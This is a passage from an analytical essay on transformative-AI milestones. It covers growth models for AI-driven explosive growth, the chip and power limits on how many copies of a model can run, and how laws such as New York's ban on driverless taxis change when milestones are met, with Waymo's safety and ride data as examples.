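In reality, capital would not stay fixed, because people could afford to build far more of it if output quadrupled. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and people invest 24 percent of output. Investment is then 8 percent of the capital stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3 percent a year. These numbers are also illustrative, but they describe a fairly ordinary economy.

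If cheap cognitive labour quadruples output, investing the same 24 percent of output adds 32 percent to the capital stock each year, or 27 percent after depreciation. Output grows at the same rate if cognitive labour remains abundant. That growth passes Cotra's 20 percent test but not Davidson's 30 percent test. Investing 27 percent of output would be enough to pass both.

This is a simple form of a feedback loop that Davidson described in 2021, in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. It assumes that doubling capital keeps doubling output, and that the economy can turn the extra output into useful machines and buildings this quickly.

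The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* disputes the first assumption, arguing that the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu result from "knife-edge" conditions. If returns to capital fall even slightly short of proportional, growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate. That is true, but the slowdown can take a long time. If doubling the capital in the example above raises output by only 87 percent, output grows by about 24 percent a year at first and still by about 18 percent once capital has grown tenfold, roughly a decade later. Such an economy would pass Cotra's test for several years.

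Erdil and Besiroglu also include research in their main model, so technology improves as the economy grows. They calculate that growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase raises output by at least about 60 percent, because better technology makes up the difference. They think the real figure is well above this. Their result is therefore less fragile than the knife-edge criticism suggests, provided that AI can do the research and that the difficulty of finding new ideas does not grow faster than it has in the past.

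They also consider whether the world would run out of resources that investment cannot increase. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the planet receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even with no gains in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years, so these limits would eventually stop explosive growth but would not keep it from starting.

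The speed of construction is a more immediate problem. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and sometimes reached about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that 30 percent is only double that peak, and that AI could help with the building. They judge it "unlikely" that shortages of land, energy or capital would block explosive growth. But the Chinese example also supports the other side, because China could buy or copy equipment that already existed elsewhere, and even its best years would have failed Cotra's test.

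The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, calls 30 percent growth "very unlikely", partly because of the second assumption. If living standards doubled every two and a half years, people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years, and they would have to keep replacing their equipment with new kinds along the way. Jones expects this to require an even bigger change in infrastructure than the move from horses to aeroplanes, which needed airports, supply chains and training. Owners of the old equipment would also try to block new equipment that would make theirs worthless.

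Jones puts the most weight on bottlenecks, meaning things people want but technology is slow to improve. More machines may not remove them. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Improving travel a great deal requires inventing a faster way to travel, which may require slow experiments. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* contains a possible response to this kind of argument. Some growth models assume that innovation helps all tasks alike, but firms would have strong reasons to direct their research at the tasks holding everything else back.

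Davidson replied to Jones that the world could become much richer without changing much infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average output per person would be about 100 times higher. Reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. AI could also provide unlimited expert medical advice, teaching and legal help through existing devices, and could guide plumbers and factory workers while they work.

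The second part of this reply is more convincing than the first. People who spend $1 million a year spend much of it on large houses, travel and land in desirable places, and providing these to eight billion people would take a vast amount of construction. Davidson's later model also supports this part of the reply, since adding cognitive labour with the same capital and technology raises output to four times its current level, not 100 times.

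### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI tried to settle some of this with a model that combines AI development and the wider economy. *GATE* (2025) describes the model, which makes it costly to expand computing hardware or other capital quickly. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report results from it in *AI and explosive growth redux*. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but it doesn't exceed 30 percent a year until AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent of them.

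Potlogea and Ho consider the default results, which include 23 percent growth in 2027, far too aggressive. They therefore added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers whose tasks disappear cannot move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth is about 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. That matches the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century but fails Cotra's test, even though a lower level of automation passed it under the default settings. The model still produces explosive growth at around full automation.

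These results are weaker evidence about the physical economy than they first appear, because the model does not explicitly include the slow spread of technology or the robots needed for manual work. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Even if developers earn lower returns and investors are uncertain, the model implies initial investment of about 15 percent of world output. An economy that invests far less will accumulate capital more slowly. However, growth in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, would make output grow faster, and the model leaves this out too.

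Other models give lower growth rates. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent a year, just short of Cotra's range. In a RAND model of 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents, including systems that can replicate themselves, could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. Added to the usual 3 percent, that would be less than 7 percent a year.

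*AI industrial takeoff* (2026) calculates the fastest rate at which 398 US industries could reproduce themselves if AI and robots did all the work, assuming no other improvement in technology. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

The calculation allows for robots that cost $30,000 each, mines and power supplies that need twice as much capital, and an average delay of six months before new buildings are ready. If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency and all output went back into production, the economy could double in 1.2 years. If people consumed some of that output, doubling would take about 2.2 years. That is growth of about 38 percent a year, which comfortably passes both tests.

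However, that rate applies to an economy designed to build more of itself, with far more machinery and metal production than any country has now. Restructuring the US economy in this way would take several years. In the article's comments, one reader argued that computer chips could be the main obstacle because chip production is so complex and slow to expand. The author doubts this, partly because chips make up a small part of the capital the economy would need, but has not investigated it in detail.

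A larger reservation is that the calculation assumes full automation. *AI industrial takeoff* concludes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. If its figures are right, this is a fair point. However, it doesn't apply to a model that can do every remote job but has no robots, because a limited number of human builders and electricians would still have to put up the factories.

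Building many more things may not raise GDP by much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes industrial expansion (growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure) from economic growth, because new kinds of products could make GDP hard to interpret. The two can also diverge when goods become cheap, as Jones's example of farming shows. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but corn has become so cheap that such gains barely affect GDP. If robot-built machinery became cheap in the same way, the number of factories could double every two years while measured growth stayed below 20 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think statisticians would be unlikely to miss explosive growth altogether. But for a threat model that depends on how many factories AI systems control, the number of factories would be a better measure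 than GDP.

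## Energy and chips: how many copies of one model can run

Even when an AI can do a job, every copy that does it needs chips and electricity. The calculations in the last section left out this constraint and let cognitive labour grow without limit.

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily perform" from the share it could "fully automate", which also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. In Davidson's example, an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks fully automates almost none of them because the world has only enough computing power to run one copy.

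The number of copies needed depends on how much work people were doing before. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could fully automate email once it can write slightly more than a billion equally good ones a day. The number needed can also change. If people who used to write emails become programmers, it will take more AIs to replace all the programmers.

Davidson's main result is how long it takes to go from AI that could fully automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could fully automate all of them. The supply of chips affects this result, even though the report is largely about capabilities.

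### One data centre

The largest operating AI data centre in November 2026 is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). IT power is the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second with about 946 MW. About 80 percent of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

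If P is a site's IT power and p is the power that one working copy needs, the number of copies it can run is

N = P / p.

At 1 kilowatt (kW) per copy, New Carlisle could run about 1,037,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 946,000. At 10 kW per copy, New Carlisle could run about 104,000 and Colossus 2 about 95,000.

Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that people could do about 53 million US jobs entirely from home. A copy that works at human speed around the clock can cover three eight-hour shifts, so replacing all these workers would take about 18 million copies. If the model can do every remote job, New Carlisle could run enough copies to replace about 6 percent of these workers at 1 kW per copy, or 0.6 percent at 10 kW. The shares would be lower if much of the work, such as answering customers, had to happen during office hours.

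### How much power a copy needs

One and ten kilowatts are round numbers chosen for illustration. The closest thing to a direct measurement is a hardware test described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). It replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing problems in public software and adds agents until the system becomes too slow for them.

The chip designer NVIDIA reports that one megawatt ran 61,400 agents on its GB300 chips but only 2,600 on its older H200 chips. That is about 16 watts per agent on the newer chips and 385 on the older ones. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

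These figures cover only the processors and their memory. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts processors at about 40 percent of an AI data centre's power, or roughly half of its IT power. Doubling the measured figures gives about 33 W and 770 W per copy.

With GB300 chips throughout, New Carlisle could then run about 32 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, well above the 18 million needed to automate all US remote work if the model could do every remote job, which it can't. With H200 chips, the site could run only about 1.3 million copies, enough to replace 4 million workers on the same assumption. Part of this gap may come from how the systems were set up. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and thinks that system may have more room for improvement.

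The power needed also depends on how much text each copy is working with. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chips must read the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own record. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its weights take up 500 gigabytes, and each copy working with about 8,500 tokens adds less than 0.3 gigabytes. With 128,000 tokens, a copy would add about 4 gigabytes, so the same chips could serve far fewer copies.

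Epoch AI estimates how many tokens a second this model could produce running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contains 8,000 tokens of text, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 570 million, 170 million or 14 million copies. Only 14 million would be too few to replace America's remote workers.

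### How many tokens make a day's work

One running copy of a model doesn't necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried to estimate the conversion in October 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models. It estimated that these chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5.

One way to convert tokens into workers is to use the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's capacity would equal 80 million workers. Another way is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take a person an hour. It typically uses 100,000 to 1 million, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000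 to about 300 million.

If each worker instead needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, the same hardware could run far fewer workers, about 100,000. Davidson used this brain estimate to calculate that companies could already run a brain's worth of computation for about $10 an hour.

The next table shows the IT power needed to replace the 53 million remote workers under each of these estimates. The figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kW per H100, which includes the chip's share of the other computing equipment. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

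| Basis of the estimate | IT power to replace 53 million workers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips | 0.6 GW |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 chips | 14 GW |
| Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 | 5 GW |
| Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-5 | 0.1 to 90 GW |
| One brain's worth of computation per copy | 120 GW |

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre site. All the world's AI data centres together had roughly 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Running the copies could take anything from a fraction of one site's capacity to several times that world total.

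The lowest figures are probably too low for a model that could do all this work, which might be much larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro or need more reasoning time. One agent per worker may also be too few. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Producing that many tokens in a day at 35 tokens a second would take eight copies running continuously, even though the engineer would still be needed.

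### Chips and power in late 2026

Electricity is only one of the limits. If a company has K chips and each can run k copies, then

N = min(P / p, K × k).

Running more copies of a model takes both chips and electricity, and chips seem to be scarcer. In early 2026, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated that the world had enough chips for 6.8 million full-time digital workers and enough electricity for 15.4 million. This is a rough calculation on a personal blog, but better evidence also suggests that chips are the tighter limit. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as the bottleneck in hardware production. It estimates that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

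The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The capacity to run agents has grown faster because newer chips also have better memory and connections to each other. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at that pace and a company's share of the world total stayed the same, a company with a tenth of the capacity it needed would have enough in about a year and a half, and one with a hundredth would have enough in about three years.

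However, other users want the same chips. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is very uncertain, partly because only the AI companies know how large the models producing those tokens are. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours.

The main difficulty with electricity is delivering it to the site. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies have struggled to get grid connections and have turned to generating power on site, usually with natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. According to *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026), developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. They will still need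 turbines and transformers, so their progress will depend on how fast manufacturers can deliver this equipment.

On-site power can also be unpopular with neighbours. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 1. Using the grid avoids them but can raise other people's bills. Wholesale electricity prices rose 76 percent in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and a market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the grid operator's forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas despite a lot of data centre construction there. Either way, residents have a reason to oppose new sites, and a delayed permit can reduce the number of copies that can run even if the model and the number of chips stay the same.

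Which input is scarce also differs between countries. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent in Europe and everywhere else, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The gap may persist, since 80 percent of the planned power that Uptime Intelligence identified in proposals from 2025 is in North America.

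China seems to be short mainly of good chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site has 170 MW of power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's. It needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity, and a larger power supply would not remove that disadvantage.

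For remote work, a country's own supply matters less than these comparisons suggest. A firm in Madrid can use a model that runs in Indiana if the law allows it and the owner has capacity to sell. A government that wanted to keep essential services running without foreign data centres would have to count only the copies it could run at home.

### How long a shortage could delay automation

Efficiency gains are the strongest reason to expect any shortage to be brief. In the benchmark, GB300 chips used about 1/24 as much power per agent as H200 chips. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports early results in which the next generation, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300. That figure is a maximum, NVIDIA sells the chips, and the firm that designed the test had not yet reviewed it. The basic energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by only about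 40 percent a year, so most of the larger gains must come from other sources, such as memory, networking and software.

For a fixed set of weights, p should keep falling. A model that can perform a task in 2026, but can't run in enough copies to automate it fully, might be able to in 2028 without retraining. The newest model may still be hard to run in large numbers, because developers have used efficiency gains to build bigger models. Ostrovsky notes that these increases in size, and the demand they create, have so far outweighed the savings. If only the newest and largest model can do a job, there may still be too little computing power for that job even as older models become very cheap to run.

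Power is probably easier to get than the long waits for grid connections suggest. It costs little compared with the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for electricity. The grid could also free up 76 GW of spare capacity if US data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. On current trends, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. But shutting down at short notice is technically difficult, and a hospital or bank that had replaced its staff with AI might not accept it.

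A company short of computing power could also use what it has for the most valuable work first. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users switch to smaller ones. Since Davidson weights tasks by pay, a shortage would lower the share of tasks that AI could fully automate, but not to zero.

If power were scarce, AI would first take over the work that produces the most value per watt, which is not always the best-paid work. Suppose replacing a lawyer who earns $100 an hour takes 10 kW, and replacing a translator who earns $30 an hour takes 1 kW. Ten kilowatts could then replace either one lawyer, for $100 of work an hour, or ten translators, for $300.

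A shortage would also raise the price of running AI, but the price could rise a lot before people became cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. On those figures, the price of AI would have to rise at least fivefold before the engineer became cheaper. Until then, the shortage would mainly limit how many firms could use AI, and the lowest-value uses would stop first.

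### Milestones that need few copies and milestones that need many

An energy shortage cannot delay a capability test much, because an evaluator needs only a few copies of the model. The same is true of Karnofsky's weapons threshold, which one copy advising one person could be enough to meet.

A milestone based on research also needs relatively few copies. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Even if each copy used as much computation as a human brain, which would take about 7 kW, 10,000 copies would need only 67 MW, or about 6 percent of New Carlisle's power. The copies would also need computing power for their experiments, which could limit the speed of a company's research much more.

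Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test is harder to classify because it depends on what AI systems "could" do. If one capable copy is enough to pass the test, energy matters only through the cost condition. If the systems must be able to do all the work at once, the test is much closer to Davidson's full automation, and a chip shortage could delay passing it by years.

Energy and chips matter most for milestones that require AI to replace a large part of the workforce, such as Cotra's growth test. Even if AI could fully substitute for people, 7 million digital workers would be too few to cause explosive growth, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. A milestone that requires AI systems to maintain their own power supply might take fewer copies, but those copies would have to control power stations and robots.

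These differences affect the order of the milestones. A company with one large data centre might be able to automate much of its own research but still lack the chips to replace a tenth of the country's remote workers. If its AI researchers then found a way to run the model on a tenth of the power and chips, the same data centre could replace ten times as many workers.

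## Regulation: one driverless system in permitted and forbidden cities

A company can have a capable model and enough chips to run it and still not replace anyone if the law reserves the job for people. Driverless taxis, for example, already carry paying passengers in some American cities but are not allowed to in others.

The main American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next". The cities it serves include San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami and Denver. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone,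 according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### What the law requires

California requires two kinds of approval. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive with nobody inside to take over, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry the public in it. Companies must also report their rides, miles and collisions, and how often remote staff help a car.

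New York doesn't allow driverless taxis. A company needs approval from both the city and the state even to test autonomous cars in New York City, as Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* Waymo received a six-month testing-only permit in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changing state traffic law to allow driverless taxis in the rest of the state, but withdrew the proposal in February 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

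Tesla's Cybercab taxi shows the difference between the two sets of rules. In September 2026 Tesla launched it without a steering wheel in six cities in Texas and Florida (Khalifeh, 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). The Cybercabs in New York have a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. The city's transportation department says Tesla is testing a "supervised" system, which doesn't count as autonomous and so needs no permit. Someone who had seen the Cybercab only in Brooklyn would probably underestimate what it can do, though Tesla may be running different software there.

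In 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office also planned to legalise driverless taxis through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after objections from labour groups, including a union that represents over 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

### Whether the software can do the job

The best independent evidence suggests that Waymo's cars drive well. This matters because New York's ban would make little difference if the cars drove too badly to succeed as taxis.

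*Rise of the machines*, a study by Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted police-recorded crashes for human drivers, but for Waymo they read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They left out freeways, which Waymo did not use during the study period.

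Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.1. IIHS reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

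These figures depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that driverless cars' crash data is much harder to sort through than human drivers' data. But Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to miss two out of every three. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study that used insurance claims and also found substantial reductions for Waymo.

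Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the Austin result greatly.

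San Francisco is the densest of the four cities, so its weaker result may be the best guide to New York. It is still a poor substitute for data from New York, which nobody can collect while the ban lasts.

The cars also need some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides. One person can help many cars, so the system could still replace most drivers, but it is not fully automated.

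### The same software in two cities

Suppose the milestone is that AI "replaces most taxi driving in the city", meaning that more than half of taxi and ride-hailing trips have no human driver. Two invented cities each have 100,000 of these trips a day, but only one permits driverless taxis.

Waymo's record in California gives a rough idea of how many trips each car could make. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* In September it gave about 51,000 rides a day in the state, or at most about 24 per car. At 20 rides per car, the driverless share of trips is

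share = L × 20 × cars / 100,000,

where L is 1 if the law allows driverless taxis and 0 if it forbids them.

With 3,000 cars in each city, the share is 60 percent in the city that permits driverless cars and zero in the city that forbids them, so the same software passes only in the first. The second city might still let the cars operate with a person at the wheel. The software could then do all the steering and braking on 60,000 trips a day without replacing any drivers.

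If each city has only 1,000 cars, the software fails in both, because the share in the permitting city is just 20 percent. It would also fail in both if there were plenty of cars but most passengers preferred a human driver or a cheaper ride. The ban changes the result only when the software would pass without it.

New York is not yet in that position. If the city has 600,000 taxi and ride-hailing trips a day, which is probably a low estimate, serving half of them would take 15,000 cars, more than three times Waymo's entire fleet. The fivefold expansion that Herger describes would be enough only if most of the enlarged fleet went to New York. The city would therefore need both legalisation and many more cars to reach the milestone.

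### What weather, cost and caution explain

A city may lack driverless taxis because of its weather as well as its laws. Most of Waymo's cities have mild winters, while New York and Boston have both snowy winters and restrictive laws, so a map of the service alone can't show whether snow or politics is the obstacle. Denver has snow and allows the service. Waymo opened there in September with only dozens of cars, so this winter should provide some evidence about whether snow is an obstacle.

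San Diego is clearer evidence that the law matters. In mid-August, California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, which Aere (2026) described in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* as the final approval the company needed for San Diego. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the first members of the public were riding by early September. Waymo had evidently done most of the mapping and testing beforehand and was waiting only for the permit.

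Across California, the same approval had a smaller immediate effect. The area covered by Waymo's reports grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, about three and a half times as many, but rides in September were only about 24 percent above the July and August average. Some of that increase probably came from Waymo's gradual return to freeways from the end of July, after a pause of more than two months. The pause was Waymo's own decision and coincided with a fall in rides.

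Dallas also had a delay that can't be explained by permits. Waymo began carrying passengers there in February but admitted only people from a waiting list until August. By then it had not begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Cost may limit expansion too. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Hong's figures cover several other businesses, so Waymo's own loss could be smaller. But its cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles that quarter without a passenger. Waymo has raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion this year, so it can afford to keep growing, though probably not in every city that permits its cars at once.

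### The medical researcher

Many people think cities that forbid driverless taxis should change their laws. But most people would want to keep the restriction in Kapoor and Narayanan's example from AI Snake Oil, in which an AI can't do a medical researcher's job because it may not run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan think society should not let AI systems run such experiments, and that it won't. They call the example extreme but think similar bottlenecks exist in virtually every job.

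The example depends on the difference between capability, which is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, which is the ability to change the environment. An AI needs only capability to design a good drug trial, but it also needs power to enrol 10,000 patients in it, and people can give or withhold that power. Human researchers also need permission, since ethics committees and regulators review their trials, but they can apply for it.

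One weakness of the example is that an AI and a person can share a job. Suppose an AI chooses the drug, designs the trial and analyses the results, while a doctor takes legal responsibility and supervises the treatment. The AI has not replaced the researcher, so it fails a test based on jobs. But if it lets each doctor run five trials instead of one, and there are enough patients and hospitals, it might pass a test based on the number of new treatments. A rule that requires a human therefore hinders milestones about replacing people more than milestones about output.

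Someone could also reply that the AI can do the whole job and that evaluators could prove it in a simulation. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could build a simulation realistic enough to be convincing. Waymo's history partly supports them, since the strongest evidence about its cars comes from tens of millions of miles on public roads, which it could drive only where the law allowed. But those miles are also some evidence of what the cars could do in New York, which has never allowed them. Similarly, if one country let an AI run medical trials, other countries could use the results as evidence about its abilities.

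### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether laws like these could together keep AI from transforming the whole economy. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which use so much computing power that they are fairly easy to find. They could interpret copyright law in a way that deprives developers of data. They could also require human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, creating an artificial bottleneck. A large and visible AI failure might frighten governments into any of these measures.

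The supervision rules are the closest to New York's ban. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation in which AI does unlimited work, and everything else moves to the tasks it cannot do, gives a sense of how much these rules could matter. If those tasks are a share f of the total, whether for technical or legal reasons, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − r)/r),

where r measures how easily one task can replace another, as in Davidson's equation. The table uses r = −1 and assumes that the rise takes ten years.

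| Share of tasks the law reserves for people | Rise in output | Average growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 58% a year |
| 25% | 16 times | 32% a year |
| 50% | 4 times | 15% a year |

The AI is the same in every row. Growth passes both Cotra's 20 percent test and Davidson's 30 percent test if the law reserves a quarter of all tasks for people, but fails both if it reserves half. The real effect would be smaller, because no AI does unlimited work and a taxi driver can't quickly become a surgeon. But the example shows that a change in the law alone could decide the result.

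Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. One reason is competition between countries. If governments come to see better AI as a matter of national security, they will find it hard to agree on limits and keep to them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

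One permissive country might be enough to reach the milestone. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output allows AI everywhere and grows by 50 percent a year, while stricter countries grow by 3 percent. World growth starts at about 12 percent and rises as the permissive country's share of the world economy increases, passing 20 percent after a little over two years and 30 percent after about four and a half. Strict laws in four-fifths of the world economy would delay the milestone by only a few years.

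This kind of competition puts little pressure on New York's ban on driverless taxis, because someone in Manhattan can't use a cheap ride in Phoenix. A factory or software company, however, may lose customers to a foreign competitor that can use AI. Bans on local services are therefore likely to last longer than bans in industries that trade across borders.

Another reason is that AI that could widely replace human labour might increase output by several orders of magnitude, which would give people strong incentives to repeal the rules or get around them. There has been similar pressure on a smaller scale in New York, where Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*), though most of it went through an Uber-backed group that campaigned on car insurance. The ban survived, but the case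 is weak evidence about what governments would do if national income could rise tenfold, because cheaper taxis benefit each passenger only a little, while drivers could lose their livelihoods.

Limits on training also become harder to enforce as training requires less computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, developers could train an equally good system with a tenth of the computing power after two and a half to four and a half years. Regulators would then have to monitor many more data centres to enforce the same limit.

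The historical evidence is less persuasive. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. England eventually repealed the bans. This suggests that governments would struggle to stop AI from spreading between countries. It is weaker evidence that they would struggle to stop people from using it openly at home, because a driverless taxi is easier to detect than a smuggled blueprint.

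There are also many activities with few rules. An AI needs no licence to write most software or design an advertisement, and AI companies' own research is lightly regulated. Growth could begin in these areas while taxis, courts and hospitals stayed much as they are. However, the table shows that even with unlimited AI labour in every unregulated activity, output only quadruples if the law reserves half of all tasks for people.

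### How quickly a change in the law takes effect

Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is about whether regulation could hold down growth for several decades. A law can change the date of a milestone much more easily. A stricter law can delay it by years while the model's abilities stay the same or even improve, and a repeal can bring it about overnight if everything else is ready.

Suppose the 3,000 cars in the city that forbids driverless operation already run with a person at the wheel. If the city lifts its ban at midnight, the cars can run without those people the next morning, and the driverless share of trips goes from zero to 60 percent with no software update. The share could fall back to zero just as fast if the city restored the ban after a serious accident.

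New York would change more slowly because most of the cars aren't there. AI that works over the internet is closer to the invented city. On the day a country repealed a ban on AI legal advice, its residents could start using a model that already ran abroad, if there were enough chips to serve them.

In a city that bans driverless taxis, the number of driverless trips stays at zero whether the software is hopeless or already safer than a human driver. Someone who tracked only that number couldn't tell what would happen if the ban were repealed. Crash rates from cities that allow driverless taxis would be a much better guide.

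## Adoption speed: the productivity test in a 2026 economic model

Once an AI system is legal, firms and workers still have to adopt it, and one definition of transformative AI depends heavily on how quickly they do.

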